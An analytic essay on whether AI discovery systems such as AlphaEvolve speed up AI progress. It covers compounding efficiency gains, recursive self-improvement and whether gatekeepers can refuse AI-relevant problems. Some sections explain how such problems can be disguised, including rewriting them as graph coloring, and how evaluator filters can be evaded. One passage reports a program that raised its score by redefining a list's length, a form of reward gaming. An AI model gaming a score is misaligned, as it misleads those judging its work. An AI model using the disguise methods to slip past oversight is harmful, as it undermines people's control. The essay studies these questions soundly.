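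Reducing the average energy a data center uses for cooling may not make room for more chips. The site must have enough power for its hottest hour, and cooling control that saves energy mostly in winter doesn't reduce that peak. To use the savings, the operator has to shift power between cooling and computing as conditions change.

Nvidia sells software that shifts power between racks of GPUs. Operators normally reserve each rack's maximum power, although most racks draw less most of the time. In Nvidia's example, a group of racks with a 540-kilowatt supply leaves 170 kilowatts unused, enough for another rack. In tests running trained models, the company reduced the reserve from 125 to 90 kilowatts per rack without lowering output, which makes room for 39% more racks. Nvidia profits from selling the additional GPUs. It acknowledges that sites used mainly for training can initially hold fewer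 racks because each rack draws more power on average.

A company can also gain computing capacity by accepting lower reliability. Data centers keep some power and equipment in reserve so that services stay online when something breaks. According to Latitude Media, Google is abandoning its usual standard of 99.999% availability for certain workloads to double its computing capacity. Training runs tolerate interruptions better than most services because no user is waiting for an answer, and faster recovery reduces the time lost to each interruption.

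## Whether small gains add up

The savings that AI systems have made in large training runs and data centers mostly range from under 1% to a few percent. Premise 2 is that such gains are too small to change how soon anyone builds a more dangerous model. Whether this is right depends on what happens after each gain. A one-off saving reduces the resources something needs and has no further effect. A repeated saving happens again, for example when engineers run the same search on every new chip. With feedback, a gain helps produce the next one, for example by improving the model inside a discovery system.

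### One percent in days of progress

AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. One can therefore size up a saving by asking how long this ordinary progress takes to match it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of R each year, a 1% saving is worth

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln R ≈ 3.7 / ln R days.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated from 231 models that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so R, the factor by which it falls each year, is about 2.8. At that rate, AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training is worth about three and a half days of progress.

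Most newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews them and gives a best guess of tenfold a year. His review lists a main estimate of sixfold from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates 3.5-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold, using only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

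| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 1% saving is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 3.5 days |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 2.9 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.0 days |
| Epoch AI's 2026 best guess | 10-fold | 1.6 days |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 0.9 to 1.3 days |

These rates are all uncertain. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have little data to fit. Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. Even at twofold, a 1% gain equals only five days of progress, so a one-off saving of that size hardly matters.

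Twelve savings of 1% each together cut training time by 11.4%, since 0.99¹² is about 0.886. Ordinary progress already cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, or about 17% a month, so the twelve savings equal about 19 days of progress. If one arrived every month on top of ordinary progress, the combined pace would be about 5% faster. A developer would welcome that, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

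### The ceiling on faster execution

Savings of this kind are also limited. A faster kernel raises the share of a chip's top speed that a training run reaches, and that share can't exceed 100%. If a run uses 40% of its chips' top speed, perfect software could make it at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. Reaching that limit would take 91 successive savings of 1%, which together would equal less than five months of algorithmic progress at tenfold a year. The practical limit is lower, because chips always spend some time moving data and waiting for one another.

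Each new generation of chips restores some of the room for improvement, but part of what a discovery system then gains only recovers efficiency lost in switching chips.

The ceiling applies to a fixed computation in a fixed number format. Switching to numbers with fewer bits raises the top speed, but developers can halve the width of an 8-bit format only three times before reaching one bit. Lower-rank schemes change the computation, although their gains have been modest so far.

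For faster execution, then, premise 2 holds up fairly well as long as there is no feedback.

### Searches that change how a network learns

A better way of training a network raises the algorithmic multiplier, which has no known ceiling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. According to Epoch AI's description of the results, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of this gain comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

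The largest figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the progress people usually credit to algorithms. Still, a single change to the method can yield a larger gain than all possible kernel tuning.

Discovery systems can look for such changes when the evaluator trains a network and measures its performance. An early success was Lion, an optimizer that Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2023 in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Their search started from AdamW, changed the program at random, and trained small networks with each candidate. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent corrections and one of their squares. Lion keeps one average and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the same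 amount at each step. On one large image dataset, Lion cut pre-training compute up to fivefold, but in language modeling it did about as well as Adam or slightly better.

Lion is also relevant to premise 1. Autotuners and superoptimizers can't affect the algorithmic multiplier, but the search that found Lion did, and it used random changes instead of a language model trained on text about neural networks. Its machine learning knowledge came from the starting program, a library of useful functions and an evaluator, all of which people supplied.

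AlphaEvolve can run searches of this kind too, and Novikov and colleagues' 2026 update reports real cases. The system improved a neural network that plans power flows in electricity grids, raising the share of problems for which the network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%. It also made Google's models for predicting natural disasters 5% more accurate overall. The update mentions progress on "neural network building blocks" without giving figures. Along with Klarna's transformer, these cases show that AlphaEvolve can improve what a network learns, but none includes a measured gain for a leading language model.

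The computing needed for testing limits such searches. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, whereas training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take one TPU v5p nearly 4 million hours at top speed. The evaluator therefore has to train a far smaller model, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

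Some gains found on small models carry over to larger ones. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examined speedruns, which are contests to train a small language model in the shortest time. Changes to the network's architecture contributed most to the gains, and most of the progress on a medium-sized model came from scaling up what had worked on the small one. The medium-sized model is still tiny by industry standards, so this is weak evidence about the largest training runs.

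### When one gain helps produce the next

Suppose that a gain of size g makes possible a further gain of k × g, which makes possible another of k² × g, and so on. For k below 1, the total is

g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k).

If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. The table starts with a gain of 1% and simply adds the later gains to it.

| k | Total after 4 rounds | Total after 12 rounds | Final total |
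|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 7.2% | 10% |
| 1 | 4% | 12% | No limit |
| 1.1 | 4.6% | 21% | No limit |

The first few rounds look much the same for k = 0.9 and k = 1.1, so it is hard to tell from early data whether a loop will fade or take off. The length of a round matters too. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve's gains as "moderate" and said its feedback loops took months. They expected more from training the next Gemini model on what AlphaEvolve finds, so that the model alone could do some of what now takes a long search.

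If a saving in computing gives researchers 1% more computing for their experiments, and experiments and human labor matter equally, research output rises by about 0.5%. If doubling all the research ever done also doubles the efficiency of algorithms, the extra research eventually makes algorithms 0.5% more efficient, which again gives researchers more useful computing. On these assumptions, k is roughly 0.5, and the original 1% grows to 2% over some years.

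If AI did all the research, the same gain would also let a company run more AI researchers on its chips. Both inputs would then grow together, and k would be 1. On these assumptions, the value of a small saving depends more on how much of the remaining research AI has taken over than on the discovery system that found it.

The third assumption is the shakiest. Economists express it as a return, r, where doubling all past research multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. With fully automated research, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many are based on algorithms improving only threefold a year, and a faster rate would raise r several-fold. They also attribute to research some gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower r.

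*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops this threshold further. Its "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and small improvements build on one another only if the number is above 1. In the paper's simplest model, making research more productive speeds up progress but doesn't change whether that progress feeds on itself. Progress can therefore be fast even when the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

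*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) tests for self-sustaining acceleration, a demanding standard under which AI must be enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labor or training compute. Two of the paper's nine authors write in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress.

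### Signs of acceleration at AI companies

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It relies on a capability index of the kind that Ho and colleagues developed, which combines many benchmarks into one scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap, a computer can fit these numbers together and place models on one scale, even models that share no benchmark. If C rises at a constant rate over time, progress is steady, and if the rise gets steeper, progress is accelerating.

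Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. As recently as September, Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

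The estimate could still be quite inaccurate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR had to leave it out, and outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

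Other measures point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, which it says almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* reports that speedups on Anthropic's recurring test of optimizing training code rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. These results and the later 69.61-fold result for Mythos 5 provide little evidence about the company's main training runs.

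Most of this acceleration comes from general models rather than restricted discovery systems. The acceleration matters for premise 2 because it changes the conditions in which a restricted system's results are used. Faster progress makes a one-off saving worth fewer days, but k is likely to be higher when AI does more of the AI research.

### Will computing hold the loop back?

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. At the growth rates given earlier, with compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms normally improving tenfold, doubling the combined pace requires algorithmic progress about 2.7 times as fast. That progress depends on compute for experiments as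 well as researchers' labor. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied labor by the square of 2.7, or about seven. Cotra estimates around ten, because ideas get harder to find as research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her square rule lets labor make up for scarce computing without limit. Critics of that view use a formula in which it can't. With research labor L and computing C both set to 1 today, and each given equal weight, the pace of research is

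pace = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, increasing one input can raise the pace only so far without more of the other. For ρ = −0.2 and an unlimited supply of AI researchers, the labor term vanishes and the pace levels off at 2⁵, or 32 times today's. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives about 30 for the same case. Even with that cap, a year or two could bring as much progress as decades at today's pace, so the dispute is partly about how strong the bottleneck is.

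The data don't settle the value of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate it. Labor could replace computing in their basic model, but not in a second model that accounted for useful experiments growing along with the largest models.

Phil Trammell of Epoch AI describes a different obstacle in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He argues that a million AI researchers help only if they can divide the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results. Many steps also have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. If the tools for coordinating research improve as fast as the supply of researchers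 grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, the technological explosion takes longer or becomes ordinary growth at a faster rate. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause an explosion eventually. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same speedrun to see when extra agents stop helping.

Ho also leans towards the view that a lack of computing power would strongly limit progress, but still gives about a 15% chance to a software improvement as extreme as 100,000-fold within a year. The two METR researchers list possible limits on data, computing and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that even new evidence may not resolve the disagreement in advance.

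Savings in computing become more valuable if computing is the bottleneck. In the formula with ρ = −0.2, 1% more computing speeds up research by about 0.5% today, but by 1% once AI researchers are unlimited. People who expect a chip shortage to slow AI therefore have particular reason to watch systems that get more work out of each chip. Faster execution could ease that limit by at most 2.5 times in the example above, while a better learning method could ease it much further.

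## AI-relevant problems that look like pure mathematics or ordinary code

Small gains could turn out to have large effects, so the operator of a discovery system might prefer to refuse the problems that produce them. Premise 3 is that people can recognize and refuse the problems whose solutions would help AI. Suppose the operator appoints a gatekeeper, a person or program that reviews each problem before the search starts. The gatekeeper has to judge from the problem whether a solution would speed up AI.

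A problem that is useful to AI can look harmless for three reasons. The people who pose it may have another purpose in mind and not know about the use. They may know but leave it out, because an abstract problem is easier to state and to search. Or they may hide it on purpose. The gatekeeper can ask for context that was left out, but asking doesn't help if the problem setters don't know about the use or are willing to lie.

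### Six problems and their uses

| Abstract problem | Use in AI | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Write a certain 16 × 16 × 16 table of 0s and 1s as a sum of 48 rank-one tables | Multiplying matrices in 4 × 4 blocks | Any calculation with large matrices |
| Pack items that arrive one at a time, each with two sizes, into as few bins as possible | Assigning jobs to machines in a data center | Loading trucks by weight and volume |
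| Find polynomials that, applied in turn, bring every number from 0.001 to 1 as close as possible to 1 | Updating weights with the Muon optimizer | Encryption, particle physics, chemistry |
| Multiply a matrix by its own transpose with as few multiplications as possible | Muon again | Statistics |
| Arrange points in eight dimensions in a dense, regular pattern | Compressing a model's weights | Sending data over noisy channels |
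| Divide a graph into eight parts of equal weight, cutting as few connections as possible | Spreading a model over eight chips | Circuit layout, physical simulations |

A specialist would easily recognize the first problem as matrix multiplication, because a 4 × 4 matrix has 16 entries and the table contains 64 ones, one for each multiplication in the textbook method. But the evaluator contains no sign of a connection to AI. Novikov and colleagues scored each search program by the lowest rank it reached and by how many of its random starts reached that rank. The packing problem's application is harder to identify, since the two sizes could represent anything, though in Google's case they represented processors and memory.

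The dense patterns in the table are lattices, which are regular grids of points. Engineers compress a model by replacing its weights with nearby values from a fixed list and storing only each value's position on the list. Rounding each weight separately amounts to using a cubic grid. Engineers can instead treat eight weights as one point in eight-dimensional space and round it to the nearest point of a lattice called E8. With the same number of points per unit of volume, this lowers the mean squared error by about 14%. QuIP#, a compression method from 2024, uses E8 to store weights in about 2 bits each instead of 16.

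In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that E8, a lattice mathematicians had studied for more than a century, gives the densest possible packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. Refusing all work on dense lattices would have blocked this proof and gained nothing, because the engineers needed only the lattice, which was already well known.

In graph partitioning, the vertices can represent the operations in a neural network, and the edges the data that pass between them. Each part of the graph then runs on one chip, and a good partition keeps the traffic between chips low. The graph itself may reveal this purpose, because a language model's graph repeats almost the same layer dozens of times. But a user can request a better method for all graphs without submitting that one, and the more general request reveals less about its purpose.

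### The sign function and the Muon optimizer

The polynomial problem has the least obvious use of the six. Muon is an optimizer that developers have used to train leading open-weight models such as Kimi K2. For each weight matrix, it keeps a running average of recent corrections. This average is itself a matrix that stretches space by different factors in different directions, and a few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces it with the closest matrix whose factors all equal 1, so that the update is equally large in every direction.

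Calculating this matrix exactly is slow on a GPU, but matrix products are fast, and a program can apply a polynomial using only matrix products. If x is a stretching factor of a matrix X, then aX + bXXᵀX has the factor ax + bx³ in the same direction. (Xᵀ is the transpose of X, with its rows and columns exchanged.) So Muon needs a few polynomials that, applied in turn, bring every factor between some small number and 1 to nearly 1. Mathematicians call this approximating the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

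Amsel, Persson and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Polar Express* that the polynomials can be chosen one at a time. The first should bring the whole starting interval as close to 1 as possible. This produces a narrower interval around 1, and the second polynomial should do the same for that interval. No other sequence of polynomials of the same degrees has a smaller worst error. The table shows the worst error for factors from 0.1 to 1 with polynomials of degree 3. The older Newton-Schulz method uses (3x − x³)/2 at every step.

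| Steps | Worst error, same polynomial each time | Worst error, best polynomial each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.004 |

An evaluator for this problem only has to find the largest error on an interval. Others had also worked on the problem for reasons unrelated to AI. Amsel and colleagues report that Jie Chen and Edmond Chow found an equivalent method for degree 3 in 2014, and that cryptographers published a similar one in 2022 for use on encrypted numbers. Muon did not exist until 2024, so no gatekeeper could have refused either project because of it.

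The new polynomials improved training slightly. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens, reached a loss (its error on new text) of 3.340 with the new polynomials and 3.398 with the best earlier ones. With ten billion tokens, the figures were 2.913 and 2.919. In a smaller model, taking more than six steps per update brought no further improvement, and neither did the exact calculation. The researchers could learn only by training models that greater mathematical accuracy stopped helping at that point.

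### Multiplying a matrix by its transpose

Each of Muon's polynomial steps begins by computing XXᵀ, which is symmetric, so a program needs to compute only about half of its entries. *XXᵗ Can Be Faster* (2025) presents RXTX, an algorithm for this product that uses 5% fewer multiplications than the best earlier methods. Its developers found it with a search that combined machine learning and combinatorial optimization and counted products rather than measuring time. In later tests on a single processor thread, RXTX was 9% faster than the standard library routine.

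Khoruzhii, Gelß and Pokutta (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search*, found still better schemes without a neural network. Their program starts with a correct scheme and repeatedly rearranges two of its products that have a factor in common. If (u, v, w) stands for the rank-one table that these three lists define, the rearrangement is

(u, v, w) + (u, v′, w′) = (u, v + v′, w) + (u, v′, w′ − w).

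Both sides add up to the same table, so the scheme stays correct. Occasionally one of the lists becomes all zeros, and the scheme then needs one fewer multiplication. For large matrices, this search reduced the number of multiplications for XXᵀ from 61.5% to 59.5% of the number needed for a general matrix product.

Neither paper's abstract mentions AI training, but in their introduction Khoruzhii and colleagues list optimizers for language models among the uses, alongside statistics and linear regression. A gatekeeper who knows the field could therefore have spotted the connection in 2025, but not a few years earlier. *Some fast algorithms multiplying a matrix by its adjoint* (2021) had already studied the same product. The obvious method splits the matrix into four blocks and takes six block products. That paper's method takes five, but it requires a matrix whose product with its own transpose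 is −1 times the identity matrix. No such matrix exists over the real numbers, because the diagonal entries of the product are sums of squares, which can't be negative.

According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical article about speeding up Muon, the polynomial steps take between 2% and 17% of training time, so even if RXTX cut all of that time by 5%, a training run would be at most 0.85% shorter. The real saving is probably smaller, because accelerators don't fully exploit the symmetry. *The 2M Multiplication Algorithm for Complex Matrices* (2026) explains that kernels compute the result in square tiles of a fixed size and waste part of the work on the diagonal tiles. With eight tiles on a side, a kernel computes 36 of the 64 tiles, or 56% of the full product instead of 50%, and removing that waste would save more than RXTX does.

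*Gram Newton-Schulz* cut the time for the polynomial steps by 40% to 50%, which shortens a training run by roughly 1% to 8%. Some of the speedup came from kernels written for particular GPUs, but much of it came from algebra. Every polynomial that Muon uses has the form x × h(x²), so a program can do nearly all the repeated work on XXᵀ and multiply by X once at the end. If X is four times as wide as it is high, XXᵀ is much smaller than X. The method then needs 68% less arithmetic than a typical program, so an evaluator that only counted operations would have rewarded the idea.

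But the first version failed in a test with a 430-million-parameter language model because rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic grew until the output contained infinite values. The developers fixed this by recomputing XXᵀ partway through.

### Why subject filters fail in principle

A gatekeeper with enough expertise could recognize all six problems in the form given here, but doing so would take a lot of work. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a mathematical problem for AlphaEvolve, and found that the system did best on large collections of loosely related problems. Expert review of each problem could easily take longer than setting it up. There is also a theoretical reason why no list of forbidden subjects can be complete.

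Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem an NP problem if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For example, it is hard to find a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications and uses only coefficients from a short list, but a computer can easily check one by adding up 48 tables and comparing the sum with the multiplication tensor. Some NP problems are NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly rewrite every other NP problem as an instance of them. One is deciding whether the vertices of a graph can be colored with three colors so that no two connected vertices match. So a computer could rewrite the search for the 48-multiplication scheme as a graph-coloring problem in which a person would see no sign of matrices. The graph would have such a coloring exactly when the scheme exists, and a computer could translate the coloring back into the scheme.

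A system with a very narrow input may accept far more problems than its designers intended. Finding the lowest-rank decomposition of a three-dimensional table is NP-hard, so someone could in principle rewrite any NP problem as a question about such tables, even if the problem is unrelated to matrix multiplication.

AlphaTensor's training included a mild, innocent form of rewriting. Fawzi and colleagues expressed the multiplication tensor in about 100,000 random coordinate systems to add variety to the training games. Each version is a different table of numbers, but they all have the same rank, and a scheme for any of them converts easily into one for the original.

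Rewriting has practical limits. It usually makes a problem much larger and obscures the patterns that a good search relies on, so a system that can solve the original may fail on the new version. The rewritten problem also grows with the work needed to check a solution. Checking the 48-multiplication scheme takes about 200,000 additions. Checking a new training method requires training a network, and a graph encoding a run of 10¹⁵ operations would be far too large to use. A kernel's speed is also hard to encode, because it depends on a physical chip. The theory is therefore most worrying for problems with short mathematical checks, which so far have brought AI the smaller gains.

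Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no software can always tell whether a program multiplies matrices. A program's purpose is even harder to determine from its code, because the same matrix product can be part of a weather forecast or a language model.

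Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every program. A gatekeeper could judge most ordinary programs correctly and refuse the ones that are too strange to understand. This policy would also block some harmless work, particularly from a discovery system, which often produces strange programs.

### Looking at the evaluator instead

A gatekeeper can learn more from the evaluator than from the problem's description, because a problem setter can leave AI out of the description, but the evaluator has to reward what the setter wants. The evaluators behind AlphaEvolve's practical gains at Google would be hard to pass off as pure mathematics, since they timed kernels on real TPUs and GPUs or simulated the company's data centers with records of past jobs.

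Searches for better ways to train a network are also among the easiest to spot, because their evaluators have to train one. This matters because the gains from such searches have no known limit. The search that doubled Klarna's training speed probably belongs here too. Google hasn't described its evaluator, but a search could hardly improve both a model's training speed and its quality without measuring them.

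Fawzi and colleagues ran AlphaTensor with and without a reward for speed and changed nothing else about the game. Both versions start from the same kind of table, so a gatekeeper can't tell them apart from the problem alone but can easily do so from the evaluator.

When AlphaTensor only counted multiplications, its best schemes for 4 × 4 blocks of ordinary numbers needed as many multiplications as Strassen's. The timed version could choose among such schemes by speed, which accounts for its lead of roughly 4 percentage points over Strassen's scheme. A ban on timing would therefore have blocked the speedup AlphaTensor added at this size, but not the one already available from Strassen's scheme.

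But a ban covers only the search. FalconGEMM later got its speedups from AlphaTensor's published schemes for grids of several sizes. The version of AlphaTensor that measured running time worked only on 4 × 4 blocks, so most of these schemes must have come from the version that counted multiplications. A filter on evaluators would have let them through, and people outside the system then turned them into faster code.

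### What the filter would catch, miss and wrongly block

One possible filter, used in the table, flags any evaluator that times code on AI chips, trains neural networks or uses records from real data centers.

| Problem | What the evaluator measures | Flagged? | Help to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block sizes for Gemini's kernel | Running time on TPUs | Yes | 1% less training time |
| The search that found Lion | Performance of trained networks | Yes | Large for some image models, small for language models |
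| Placing jobs at Google | Wasted capacity on past jobs | Yes | Indirect |
| The 48-term decomposition | Number of terms | No | Little so far |
| XXᵀ with fewer multiplications | Number of multiplications | No | Under 1% of training time |
| Muon's polynomials | Largest error on an interval | No | Slightly lower loss |
| Encryption code for TPUs | Running time on TPUs | Yes | None directly |

The filter catches the cases with the clearest effect on AI, and most of what it misses has little effect. *Gram Newton-Schulz* suggests this may not last, since its algebra removed two thirds of the arithmetic from a step that can take 17% of training time. People found that idea, but a discovery system that counted operations might have found it too.

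The filter can also miss an evaluator that only predicts running time, as TVM does for most candidates, though such tools still need some real timings. The filter works only if the operator can inspect the evaluator. If customers run it on their own machines and send back only a score, the operator can't tell whether that score is a running time.

The gatekeeper has to find out what the evaluator measures, since its hardware and vocabulary can both be misleading. A cruder filter that flagged every evaluator running on an accelerator would also block any mathematics that someone tests on one. A keyword search would do no better. The program from which AlphaEvolve developed its matrix multiplication schemes contained a loss function and the Adam optimizer, as a program for training a network would.

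### Encryption code on AI chips

Even a careful filter has trouble with code that isn't meant for AI but runs on AI chips. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) concerns a type of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. A hospital could use it to have a cloud company analyze patient records without revealing them. But such calculations take between 100 and 100,000 times as much computing and memory as normal ones.

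The evaluator rejected any candidate that gave wrong results or weakened the encryption, and scored the rest by how fast they ran on a TPU. Within 24 hours, using 100 TPUs, AlphaEvolve cut the running time of the main operation in one encryption method from 10 milliseconds to 4. It made two operations of another method 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

Three changes produced most of the largest gain. AlphaEvolve combined eight rounds of a loop, so the chip didn't reload the same parameters each time. It split a large array in two, which let the chip load some of the data while computing. It also removed a conversion to 8-bit whole numbers, which nearly halved the remaining time. The conversion was unnecessary because the values lay between 0 and 255, and the chip's usual 16-bit format represents all of these exactly.

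None of this code trains a neural network, and the last change depends on a fact about the encryption method. The other two are general techniques for TPU programs that Google's engineers could just as well learn from tuning AI code. People do use one of the two encryption methods to run machine learning models on private data, which makes the models easier to use with sensitive records but not more capable.

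Refusing this project would have held back a useful privacy technology and barely slowed AI. But if the operator makes an exception for encryption, someone has to confirm that the code is for encryption. A related task is automatically checking that AlphaEvolve's code does the same thing as the original, which Gorantala and colleagues describe as an unsolved research problem. For now, a programmer reviews the best version before it goes into the library.

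An operator could do something similar by using the evaluator to pick out the problems that involve AI chips and having an engineer read the code for those. Here the engineer would need to know both encryption and AI well. The encryption program turns polynomial multiplication into a matrix product so that it can use the part of the TPU built for neural networks, and a kernel for that product can look much like one from a language model.

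## Who chooses the problems

Premise 4 is that the people who set the problems will decline to pose any that would help AI. If they declined, an operator could leave the system unrestricted. The person who poses a problem usually knows what it is for, while a gatekeeper has to work it out.

AlphaEvolve's users choose the problems it works on. Novikov and colleagues describe a division of labor in which people define "What?" and the system works out "How?", so the same software could serve both pure geometry and Gemini's training. This suggests that a discovery system's contribution to AI depends more on who chooses its problems than on its knowledge.

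### The argument for the thesis

The argument has four steps:

- A discovery system improves whatever its evaluator rewards.
- The problem setter chooses the evaluator.
- A system with no knowledge of AI can still help AI development if the setter knows which problem to pose.
- A system with a lot of knowledge about AI contributes little to it while it works on unrelated problems.

Evaluators steer the search, sometimes in directions the problem's setter didn't intend. One AlphaEvolve user found that a program had defined a new kind of list and redefined its length, which raised the score without solving anything. Such loopholes waste the setter's time, but they don't shift the system from a geometry problem to AI research.

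AlphaTensor's timing experiment and ATLAS support the claim that a system with no knowledge of AI can speed up AI training. In both cases, people picked matrix multiplication and the program only had to make it faster. The evidence that such a system could find better training methods is weaker, because people supplied the machine learning knowledge in the search that found the Lion optimizer.

The thesis compares the influence of the problem setter with that of the system's knowledge of machine learning, and researchers have made only half of that comparison. AlphaEvolve has had many different problem setters, and its contribution to AI has ranged from nothing to a faster Gemini. Nobody has kept the setter and the problem the same and removed the system's knowledge of machine learning. Klarna's project suggests that this knowledge can matter. The company's engineers report that AlphaEvolve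 tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". These rewrites went beyond the kernels, and a system trained without any text about neural networks might not have proposed them. The thesis is therefore better supported for faster execution than for new ways to train.

### Earlier proposals for directed systems

Writers on AI safety have long proposed systems that do only the tasks people assign them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky contrasted agents, which act on their own conclusions, with tools, which show their conclusions to the user. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on task-directed AGI, on the website Arbital, describes a much more capable system that carries out a series of limited orders.

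Both proposals aim to keep a system from pursuing goals of its own, and neither stops a user from asking for faster AI. Yudkowsky does name moral hazard as a related drawback. As long as users have a system that follows orders, they are tempted to misuse it, since they can do so with any new order.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applies more closely to discovery systems. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services that each do a bounded task, including developing new AI services. AI research could then speed itself up without any single system that improves itself. He argues that human oversight need not slow this process much, but warns that the services could also empower people with bad intentions. On this view, narrow systems that accelerate AI are a normal part of how the technology develops. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini fits this description, since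 it was a bounded task that people chose and checked.

### Who has set AlphaEvolve's problems

The problems in the 2025 tests came from two main sources. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, suggested open questions in mathematics. The four engineering problems came from Google's own computing systems. Novikov and colleagues say they worked on these components because the components run repeatedly over a long period, which makes any improvement highly valuable.

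Paying customers were the next group to choose problems. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) presents sixteen organizations that used AlphaEvolve before or at its general release. The table shows four of them alongside the earlier problem setters.

| Problem setter | Problem | Connection to AI development |
|---|---|---|
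| Google's engineers | Kernels, TPU circuit, job placement | Direct, except for job placement |
| Outside mathematicians | Open questions in mathematics | None intended |
| Klarna | Training one of its largest models | Direct, for its own model |
| Pebble | Predicting how fast GPUs will run a trained model | Direct, for inference |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Kernels for the GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer | Possible, since AI uses similar chips |
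| FM Logistic | Routes through a warehouse | None |

Pebble's problem shows how ordinary these requests can be. An Nvidia tool that recommends settings for running AI models multiplied its speed estimates for every workload by the same correction factor, 0.8. AlphaEvolve found a formula that adjusts the correction to each workload, which cut the tool's error by 56%. Better estimates lead to better settings, although Pebble doesn't report how much faster its models run.

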